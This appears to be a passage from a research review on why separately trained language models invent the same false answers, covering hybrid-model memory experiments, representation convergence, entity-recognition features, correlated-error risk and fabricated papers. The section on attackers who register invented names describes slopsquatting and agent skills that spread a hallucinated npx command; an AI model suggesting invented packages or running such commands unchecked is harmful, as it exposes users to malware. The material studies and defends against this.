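The more robust finding is that, over a wide range of thresholds, the lures were more similar to the studied words than unrelated words were. This supports the idea that a system will confuse related items if it judges them only by similarity of meaning, but it doesn't show that such a system has to make these errors. A studied word has a similarity of exactly 1 with its own stored embedding, so a system that kept the embeddings could reject every lure by requiring a perfect match.

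### Models that keep only a summary

Some recent language models store the prompt in two ways, so researchers can test what happens when the exact words are missing. In most models, a mechanism called attention lets each new token draw on a stored record of every earlier token. Hybrid models combine this with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates as it reads. The state can't keep a separate entry for every word of a long text, so it works more like a running summary.

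In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had hybrid models read a list of eight to ten associated words. They then deleted either the attention record or the recurrent state and asked whether the lure, a related word not on the list, had appeared. As a control, they asked about absent words after lists unrelated to those words.

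| Model | Lures accepted, recurrent state only | Unrelated words accepted, recurrent state only | Lures accepted, attention only | Unrelated words accepted, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 29% | 20% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 60% | 56% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 32% | 11% |

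With both pathways intact, all six models rejected every lure. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B responded much like Roediger and McDermott's students, accepting nearly all the words on the list, almost as many lures and few unrelated words. The state was enough for recognizing words as familiar but not for reproducing a specific item. When the four smaller models had to look up an exact value in a short dictionary using only this state, they never succeeded.

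The results for the larger models are less clear. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-27B and Falcon-H1-34B with only one random seed. With the recurrent state alone, Qwen3.5-27B recognized only 48% of the words that had been on the list. Falcon-H1-7B accepted many unrelated words even with attention, so part of its error rate reflects a general tendency to answer yes.

Deleting half of a model's memory also creates a condition that didn't occur in training, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause some of the errors. In another experiment, they combined the attention record from one text with the recurrent state from another, so that neither was empty. The models' answers used facts from the attention record and the language of the recurrent state. This strengthens the evidence that the two parts hold different information, but the researchers didn't repeat the false-memory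 test with combined memories.

Another test used words made from parts of other words. After a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", models with only the recurrent state often accepted "sunlight" as a word from the list. They rarely did so when the list contained only one of the two parts. The recurrent state seems to preserve the parts of words but not which parts belonged together.

### Where the comparison with people holds

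Models usually reject lures because they can check the list. The words stay in the prompt and attention gives the model access to each one, so the test is more like letting a person look back at a written list than asking what she remembers. When a programmer asks for a package, the registry is normally not in the prompt, so the model has to rely on what its weights retain from training, which is far from a complete copy of the text. Knowledge in the weights is therefore a closer parallel to human memory, and tests that put the list in the prompt provide little evidence about it.

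The parallel isn't exact, because models can reproduce some frequently repeated passages word for word. The recurrent state also differs from the weights, since it summarizes one prompt, while the weights change slowly over an enormous number of texts. The hybrid experiments show what can happen when a model has a summary without the original, but not how often this happens with knowledge from training.

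People and models are most alike in the content of their errors. Both fill gaps with what usually occurs, and individuals that have learned the same patterns fill them in the same way. When models described a meeting between Nietzsche and Watt, they made something like the schema error of Brewer and Treyens's participants, who remembered books that were not in the office. In both people and models, agreement is also concentrated on a few items.

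The comparison with human false memories works less well for how the errors arise. In the laboratory, a person confuses something she thought of with something she heard. A model that invents a package name may not be confusing it with anything, because the model has to produce some name whether or not it has learned a relevant one. Many of Roediger and McDermott's students also reported remembering the moment they heard the lure. A model's confident wording isn't comparable evidence of such an experience, since the model learned that style from its training text and post-training.

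The students in the word-list experiments could leave out words they weren't sure of, and the participants in the office experiment could leave out the books. Models can also decline to answer, but the benchmarks that developers use often reward guessing. A shared false memory in people may therefore reflect a stronger belief than a shared invention in models does, even when the errors look the same.

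### A test with invented packages

Researchers could adapt the word-list method to invented entities by training a model on documentation for a set of packages with deliberate gaps. The documentation might cover 50 imaginary file formats. For 40 of them, it would describe a reader, a writer and a parser, with names like `blick-reader`, `blick-writer` and `blick-parser`. For each of the other ten, it would omit one of the three. If it described only `zorb-reader` and `zorb-writer`, `zorb-parser` would be the critical lure. After training, the researchers would ask the model for a package that parses Zorb files, without including the documentation in the prompt.

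A second copy of the model would learn from the same documentation with arbitrary package names, so that no convention predicted the missing ones. If the first copy named the lures much more often than the second, that would show that a convention is enough to make a model invent a specific name that appears nowhere in its training text. Giving the first copy the full list of packages in the prompt should remove most of the errors. If it didn't, the distinction between the prompt and the weights would explain less than it seems to.

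The same set-up could help to separate the human theories:

- To test association, some documents could mention Zorb files and parsers together without naming a package. More false answers would suggest that the link between the words matters in addition to the naming rule.
- To test gist, the researchers could ask whether `zorb-parse` and `parse-zorb` exist as well. A model that had kept only the general idea should accept these almost as readily as `zorb-parser`.
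- To imitate a delay, they could continue training on unrelated text. If models forget as gist theory says people do, the real names should fade faster than the lures.

Programmers could study the same documentation and take the same test a week later. If they named the same missing packages as the models, the analogy would hold for invented entities as well as for words and images. If they instead left those answers blank and gave the models' names only when told to guess, people and models would share the guess, but only the models would present it as fact.

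## What convergence shows about how models store knowledge

When models from four companies invent the same package name, it is natural to conclude that they have learned similar things about packages. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Separately trained models produce the same invention.
2. They didn't copy it from a common source.
3. Therefore, they hold similar general knowledge of what such a thing would be called.

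Churilov's 104 shared names are good evidence that models produce the same inventions. Showing that the models didn't copy these names is much harder. Even if they didn't, the overlap wouldn't yet show how models store knowledge, because the prompt may have allowed few other names.

### Rival explanations

| Explanation of a shared name | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The training text contained the error | The name appears in text older than the models, and removing that text and retraining gets rid of it |
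| One model learned from another's output | The name appears only in models newer than the one that started it, along with that model's other habits |
| The prompt left few options | Rewording the prompt breaks the agreement |
| The models share general knowledge | They also agree on names for made-up subjects that no text mentions |

Models copy some errors, such as "vegetative electron microscopy", but copying can't account for every invented package. Ravichander and colleagues searched OLMo's training data and found no trace of most of the packages it had invented. Nobody has been able to run the same search for the 104 shared names, which are more likely than most invented names to have a common source.

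Learning from another model's output is a good explanation for Elara, a name that novelists hardly ever use, but a less convincing one for invented package names. A company can most easily train a new model on text from its own older ones, so this explanation predicts that models from the same company will have similar lists. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the least similar lists in Churilov's study. This evidence isn't decisive, because companies don't publish which models supplied training text for which.

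A prompt can limit the options in two ways. If a programmer asks for code that uses the PyGlove library, the prompt already contains the name, so models need almost no knowledge to give the same one. If she asks for a Zorb parser, the prompt narrows the options only for a model that has learned how Python programmers name packages, so agreement depends on both the prompt and general knowledge.

*Shared Imagination* illustrates the second case. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the made-up questions by meaning, the questions clustered by college subject but not by the model that wrote them. The subject alone led 13 models to write much the same kind of question. But older models scored near chance on those questions, so agreement also required something newer models had learned, even if only how exam questions work.

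The most direct test would be to ask several models for packages on newly invented subjects, such as "Zorb". The models could not have learned those package names from a document or an older model. Until someone runs that test, the inference is reasonable for names that follow an obvious convention, such as `@ember/service`, and weak for the rest. Even where the inference holds, it shows only that the models follow similar rules, not that they store those rules in similar ways.

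### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers compare how models store what they have learned by looking at their representations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each input. Each model arranges these numbers in its own way, so researchers compare which inputs have similar representations within each model, rather than the numbers themselves.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. Within each model f, the similarity of items i and j is the inner product of their representations:

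K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

For each item, the researchers found its nearest neighbours in both models and calculated the share that matched. The more capable the language model, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were also more alike.

Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", and name the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. They suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

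The score for language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is high. The usual set-up compares each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023). A score of 0.16 is far above chance, but on average more than eight of an item's ten nearest neighbours still differ between the two models.

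The paper also describes an idealized world in which networks that learn from images and networks that learn from text end up with the same similarities:

K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

This has the same form as Ψ, the measure Sun and colleagues used to link words in a prompt to a confabulation. It is high when a occurs more often near b than it does overall. The proof assumes that every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it, but every photo and caption loses some.

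Huh and colleagues expect hallucinations to decline as models grow, provided the training data is rich enough. That seems right for facts in the data. But models that converge on which things usually occur together will also share expectations about names. Learning more about how programmers name packages doesn't help a model with a package that no text describes, and it could make different models' guesses more alike.

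### Criticisms of the evidence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common similarity scores rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. One such score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities in two models at once. The score expected by chance rises with the length of the representations, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck.

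To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and captions many times and scored each shuffle. If s is the real score and τ is the score that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. If τ is 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 falls to about 0.17.

After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

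The correction may hide real convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting a maximum over layers can remove the trend in CKA, and concludes that whether whole representations converge is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

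Models can even score highly without training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, so a high score can reflect shared architecture instead of shared knowledge.

Other objections are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but argues that the world isn't a representation and so can't be what representations converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity doesn't settle what a representation is about. For instance, two models might both place `pyzorb` close to `zorb-parser` without representing either package as real.

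### Translating between embedding spaces

If two models organize meaning in the same way, it should be possible to translate between them without a dictionary. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a program that does this for models that turn passages into embeddings. They trained it on one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages. The training rewarded translations that a second network couldn't distinguish from real embeddings, that matched the original embeddings when translated back, and that preserved the similarities between passages.

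Jha and colleagues tested the translation method on new passages by searching for the right embedding among 8,192 candidates. For text similar to the training passages, the right embedding was closest to the translation 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. The method did much worse on medical records. For one pair, the translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the right embeddings, but the right one was closest only 1% of the time.

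The main result is good evidence that separately trained models organize meaning in similar ways, at least for familiar kinds of text. But the medical records show that this similarity does not fully explain shared inventions. A translation can capture roughly what a record is about without identifying it, while two package names match only if every letter is the same.

### From representations to words

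Similar representations can produce different words, because a tiny difference can change which word is most likely. Suppose one model gives `zorb` a probability of 51% and `pyzorb` 49%, and another gives them the reverse. Their probabilities are almost identical, but at temperature 0 the first model always writes `zorb` and the second always writes `pyzorb`. Post-training can widen this difference between models, and a similarity measure based on neighbours might barely change as a result.

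Models can also produce the same words from different representations. One model might have memorized `pyzorb` from a forum post while another builds it from a naming rule. A one-line program that puts `py` in front of the subject would produce the same name without having learned anything.

Finding that models share inventions therefore doesn't establish that they have similar representations, or vice versa. Researchers could test for a link by checking whether open models with more similar representations also invent more of the same packages.

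### Features for known and unknown names

Models can converge on the same invented answer only if they answer when they lack the information, instead of declining. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied this behavior in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts.

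The researchers tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma, one feature responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The model therefore does represent some slightly altered names as unfamiliar.

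Strongly amplifying the unknown-name feature made Gemma decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made Gemma decline a question about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the known-name feature made Gemma invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The unknown-name feature also weakened the connection through which later layers normally retrieve facts about a name.

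Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained version of Gemma, but the features also affected the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to decline to answer by building on a distinction it had already learned.

### How a half-familiar name triggers an answer

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks the chat model a question, features that lead it to decline are active by default, but a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes and declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball.

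A half-familiar name can suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the relevant facts. Asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the recognition features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

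Recognizing a name helps determine whether a model answers, but the content of the answer has to come from elsewhere, in this case presumably from Karpathy's association with deep learning. If several models partly recognize the same names, they will tend to answer the same questions without having the facts, and similar associations may then lead them to the same wrong answer.

This is harder to apply to packages, because the model writes the name itself instead of reading it in the question. It might answer simply because the words "Python" and "parser" are familiar. Models also differ in how readily they answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models often declined to describe people they didn't recognize, while others always produced a confident biography.

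### Do models use these features?

Later studies also find that models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but cast doubt on how much the published features control the response. Ferrando and colleagues steered the model with a signal about twice as strong as its entire normal activity at that point. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated this steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and the share that Gemma declined rose from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature to a high value that occurs naturally, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

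They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known ones. Gemma declined the questions about unknown names 27.7 points more often than the matched ones. Copying the value closed only about 12% of that gap, or 3.4 points, which again could be chance.

Another of their experiments is relevant to half-familiar names. It compared questions that used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", with the same questions using a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the model's activity at the common name into the rare-name question recovered almost the whole gain, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it. The feature may indicate that a name is familiar, but it doesn't carry the facts needed to answer the question.

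Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the average difference in activity between known and unknown names. In Llama, copying this signal reproduced 89% of the gap in how often the model declined, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% and removal eliminated 61%. So two models can both distinguish known names from unknown ones but use the distinction differently.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between detection and behaviour. A classifier using Gemma's activity perfectly separated 50 questions about fake entities from 50 about real ones. But when the researchers amplified the average difference between the two groups, the model fabricated more answers. Many of the fakes had obviously invented names, such as Norlandia, so the classifier may have relied partly on how the names looked.

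Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, suggest why a model might answer anyway. For ten models, they measured the difference between two logits at the start of the response:

margin = highest logit for a word that begins an answer − highest logit for a word that begins an admission of ignorance

On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B favoured answering by a margin of 3.25, which made the answering word about 26 times as likely as the declining word (e^3.25). Answering was the more likely choice on 27% of all the unanswerable questions. The parts of the model that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control, not of knowledge.

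This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that declining to answer is the default, but the two groups studied different models, and Nguyen and colleagues asked questions that have no definite answer or lack necessary information rather than questions about unfamiliar names. On either account, a model can answer despite an internal signal that it lacks the facts.

### Is a stable invention a belief?

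If a model registers that it lacks the facts, it would be odd to say it believes its own invention. Repetition isn't enough for belief, since a faulty calculator also gives the same wrong answer every time. Someone who believes a software package exists will normally say so when asked, rely on it in other decisions, and change her mind when she can't find it in the registry. It is reasonable to expect similar behavior from a model before calling its invention a belief.

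Models can often spot invented claims when researchers ask about them directly, but self-consistent errors are harder for them to recognize. Tan and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true. Qwen2.5-14B rated a right answer above a self-consistent error 71% of the time on trivia but only 53% of the time on science questions, barely better than guessing.

Inside the model, self-consistent errors also resemble right answers more closely than errors that vary between samples do. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a probe correctly ranked self-consistent errors against right answers 79% of the time, compared with 92% for varying errors. This makes self-consistent errors more like sincere mistakes. But 79% is well above chance, so the model's activity contains some sign of the error, or perhaps just of an unfamiliar question.

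Some self-consistent errors might therefore count as beliefs in a modest sense, if the model also relies on them in other answers. There isn't enough evidence to say this of the 104 shared package names, because Churilov sampled each answer only once and didn't ask the models whether the packages existed.

### A stored false fact or a rebuilt name

A model that always answers `pyzorb` may have stored the false fact that a package of that name reads Zorb files. It may also have stored only a naming rule and rebuild the name each time. Similarly, a child may always get the same sum wrong because she memorized a wrong answer or because she never carries the one. Her other sums would reveal which. Four interventions could separate the two cases in a model:

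| Intervention | If the model stored a false fact | If it rebuilds the name |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about imaginary Blick files instead | No particular name | `pyblick` |
| Train it on a new convention, with names that end in `-kit` | Still `pyzorb` | `zorb-kit` |
| Teach it that `pyzorb` doesn't exist | The error mostly disappears | It invents a similar name, and still offers `pyblick` |
| Remove every document that contains `pyzorb` and retrain | The name disappears | The name remains |

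Asking about Blick files is the easiest test, since it doesn't require access to the weights. But it isn't decisive, because a model could have stored `pyzorb` as a fact and still follow the rule for Blick. Changing the convention is more informative, as long as researchers also check real packages whose names begin with `py`. If the model starts renaming those too, the new training has overwritten stored facts as well as the rule.

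Researchers could also disable the parts of the model that contribute most to `pyzorb`. This should barely change the names it invents for other subjects if `pyzorb` is a stored fact, but should change many of them if it comes from a naming rule. Given Che and Li's results, researchers would be wise to disable these parts by setting them to values that occur naturally, since extreme values can produce effects that the model never shows in ordinary use.

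Atmakuru and Goyal found that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to repeat their own false statements, so a name that a model first built from a rule could later become a stored one. Two models can also agree when one has stored the name and the other rebuilds it. Their agreement is evidence of shared general knowledge only if the name behaves like a rebuilt one in both models.

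## Risk when many users receive the same error

Suppose a thousand people each rely on a language model for one answer, and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. On average, 50 of them will get a wrong answer, whether or not they share errors, because the average depends only on each person's chance of error. Sharing errors does change how far the actual number is likely to be from 50. If the errors are unrelated, the number will usually be between 36 and 64. If all thousand people get the same answer, it will be either 0 or 1,000.

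### The same average with a wider spread

Let p be each person's chance of a wrong answer, n the number of people, and r the correlation between any two people's errors. One person's result has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of people has a covariance of r times that. Adding up the n people and the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, then dividing by n², gives the variance of the share in error:

p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

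The standard deviation is the square root of this. For p = 0.05 and n = 1,000, it grows quickly with r.

| Correlation r | Average share in error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.7 points |
| 0.01 | 5% | 2.3 points |
| 0.1 | 5% | 6.9 points |
| 0.3 | 5% | 12.0 points |
| 1 | 5% | 21.8 points |

Adding more people doesn't reduce the standard deviation much. The 1/n term shrinks as n grows, but the r term stays the same, so with r = 0.3 the standard deviation would still be about 12 points for a million people.

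The correlation depends on how unevenly a model's errors are spread over questions. If the model invents a package every time on 5% of questions and never on the rest, people who ask the same question are always right or wrong together, and r = 1, whereas if it has a 5% chance of inventing one on every question, their errors are unrelated, and r = 0. In the 2024 test by Spracklen and colleagues, most invented names reappeared in either all ten reruns or none, which is closer to the first case. But people mostly ask different questions, so the correlation across all of a model's users must be much lower than among those who ask the same one. The 0.3 is only an illustration.

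A wider spread matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors. A company's security team might be able to clean 50 infected computers in a week but not 500.

An attacker can also raise the average harm without changing the average number of errors. If 50 programmers all get the same invented package name, an attacker who registers it reaches all 50, rather than the one they would reach if each programmer got a different name.

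### Votes and independently written programs

Correlation also limits how much we gain by consulting several systems. If every pair of systems has correlation r, averaging n of them reduces variance only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent systems. With r = 0.3, 15 systems are equivalent to about three independent ones, and adding more systems can't raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

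Suppose three systems, each wrong 5% of the time, vote on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7% of the time. If their errors are identical, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, so voting doesn't reduce the error rate. Between these extremes, the result depends on how the errors cluster. If the systems' answers are identical on 30% of questions and independent on the rest, for example, the correlation is 0.3 and the majority is wrong 2.0% of the time.

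Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs is supposed to outweigh one team's mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each program on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

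Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Some of the shared failures came from the same gap in reasoning. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program could calculate the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Shared wrong answers on exams may have a similar cause.

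Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that at least two programs in a typical group of three failed together on about 37 cases in a million, while a typical single program failed on about 700. If the failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on only about one case in a million. Knight and Leveson therefore don't reject N-version programming, but they warn that it may be less reliable than theory predicts. Their evidence comes from versions of one fairly short program.

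*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out that interest in the method has returned because language models make extra versions cheap. But if one model writes all the versions, they will probably share more mistakes than the versions written by 27 students did.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field has the same plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like that disease.

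In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the list's runner-up. If it had ranked the candidates itself, it could often have hired its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is better on average than the runner-up.

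They prove that, under this and one further condition, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. In this case, monoculture lowers the average outcome as well as widening the spread.

The result depends on the firms competing for the same people. Programmers don't use up a package by installing it, so there is no similar reason to expect shared invented packages to outnumber unshared ones. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

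An average can also hide who bears the errors. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied whether several systems fail the same people, which they call outcome homogenization. Their measure is

observed share of people whom every system fails / share expected if failures were unrelated

If three employers' systems each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are unrelated, we would expect 0.8% of applicants (0.2³) to be wrongly rejected by all three. If 8% actually are, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 10. This ratio is hard to compare between systems of different accuracy because its maximum depends on their error rates. The maximum is 25 here, but would be 400 if each system wrongly rejected 5%.

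In experiments on three datasets, systems with shared training data failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. Training only a small classifier on top of the model consistently made failures more uniform than retraining the whole model did.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated hiring with language models. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If each firm ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get none (0.75²⁰). When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the rejections were not necessarily all errors.

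The people who get confabulated answers from every model are probably those who ask about obscure subjects. A programmer who works with popular file formats will rarely need a package that doesn't exist, but one who works with a rare format may get an invented package name from every model she tries.

### Attackers who register invented names

An invented package name usually causes only an error message, because there is nothing to install. It becomes dangerous if someone registers the name and publishes malicious code under it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It resembles typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings of real names. Repetition makes the attack attractive, since a name that a model invents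 only once will probably never yield a victim.

*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024) describes the best-known test. Language models often told users to install `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist under that name. Bar Lanyado, then a researcher at the security company Lasso, registered the name with an empty, harmless package and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to see how many downloads came from automated scanners. He found that several large companies used or recommended his `huggingface-cli` package, and that the installation instructions for an Alibaba research project included it.

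The 30,000 installations show that many people or programs will install a package with a plausible wrong name, but not that models caused them to do so. The AI company Hugging Face offers a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli` inside a package with another name, so people could easily make the same mistake themselves or copy it from instructions like Alibaba's. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and says it isn't clear whether they resulted from generated code.

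### How often registrations happen

Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 package names that five models had invented, or 1.1%, were registered within about six months. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty package, and a third was a placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, and researchers and defenders also register such names, so the number of attacks could be from one to 23.

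He had accidentally published an earlier list of the shared names in April 2026, and it stayed online until November. This also let him test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. In the main comparison, which used names of similar length and frequency, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

This result is reassuring but weak evidence. The study was likely to detect an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10%. Few attackers may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. A prominent list of names that were still available might attract much more interest.

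Models also suggest names that attackers have already used. At least 23 of the names in the study, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI, had hosted malware that the registries removed before the models suggested the names. These names aren't strictly inventions, because packages with those names once existed and the models may have learned the names from text about them. Suggesting them is still dangerous, although npm has replaced its 13 with placeholders.

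There are signs of larger campaigns. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, under names that resemble those models invent. But attackers also choose plausible names to deceive people, so the resemblance doesn't show that these names came from a model.

The problem affects code repositories as well as packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models often guess the wrong owner when a user asks for a repository by name alone, and a coding assistant may then fetch whatever is at the wrong address. If the assistant runs commands without asking, the user has no chance to notice the mistake first.

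### Invented authors and journals

Invented researchers and journals now appear in scholarly archives too. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for papers from the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*, and found 1,655 records that they consider fake. Neither title matches a journal in Crossref, a large registry of scholarly publications, although websites with those titles exist and claim the identification numbers of real journals.

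The dates are the clearest sign of deception. The papers have listed publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but 99% of them entered the central register of identifiers in March or April 2026. Uploaders choose the publication date on Zenodo, while the register adds its own date automatically. The uploads averaged about 25 a day over the two months, which suggests an automated process.

Elena Vasquez, the expert Claude usually invents, was the most frequent author in the collection, although the researchers had searched by journal and not by author. She still appears on only 77 of the 1,655 records (4.7%). Liam Chen appears on 74 and Sofia Jensen on 48, but neither was a name the models regularly invented in the researchers' tests. Most of the collection therefore shows mass fabrication, and only a small part shows a model's repeated confabulation reaching the scholarly record.

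One paper on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, lists as authors both Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne, the names that Claude and Gemini, respectively, usually give to invented experts. In late 2025, ResearchGate pages combining models' stock surnames were about as common as pages combining other surnames of similar origins. By April 2026, the number of pages with stock surnames had risen to 62 a month, while the number in the comparison group had stayed between 2 and 11.

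Some fake papers carry the names of real researchers, so a filter for stock invented names would miss them. The computer scientist Alan Said learned from a Google Scholar alert that he was listed as the author of a paper he had never written, according to a Times Higher Education investigation summarized in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026). After he complained, the paper stayed online under another name, and two days later under a third. Related journals had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known AI researchers.

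### Published inventions as input for later models

Once a made-up claim is online, it can reach users again. A chatbot with a search tool may find the page and repeat the claim, this time with a source. A developer may also collect the page as training data, and the next model may learn the claim from it. Some steps in these loops have happened, but a complete loop is still only a concern.

The clearest case of copying involves agent skills, files of instructions for AI agents. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, found 237 code repositories that told agents to run `react-codeshift`, an npm package that had never existed. Its name combines those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen traced every copy to a single upload of 47 machine-written skills in October 2025. Most of the repositories were direct copies of the whole project,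 and one was a Japanese translation.

Eriksen registered the name himself and put nothing harmful in the package. According to him, such packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads from automated systems on the first day and none afterwards. This one kept getting one to four a day, which he attributes to agents following the instructions. The number is small, and it isn't possible to tell from the downloads alone whether an agent or a person made them.

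This case also shows that a single error can put the same invented package name in 237 repositories. Those repositories are not independent evidence of convergence, or evidence that the package existed.

On the search route, Said's alert shows that a fabricated paper can reach a major academic index. But Semantic Scholar, another index, contained none of the 1,655 Zenodo records as of May 2026, and Brzozowski and Chung say the contamination has not yet spread through citations.

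Through training, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably passed from damaged text into several models, and Elena Rodriguez, whom Claude invented, passed into models that researchers had trained on documents Claude wrote. But the first error didn't come from a language model, and the second didn't have to survive on the open web. Neither case shows a model's invention reaching a public page and then a later model.

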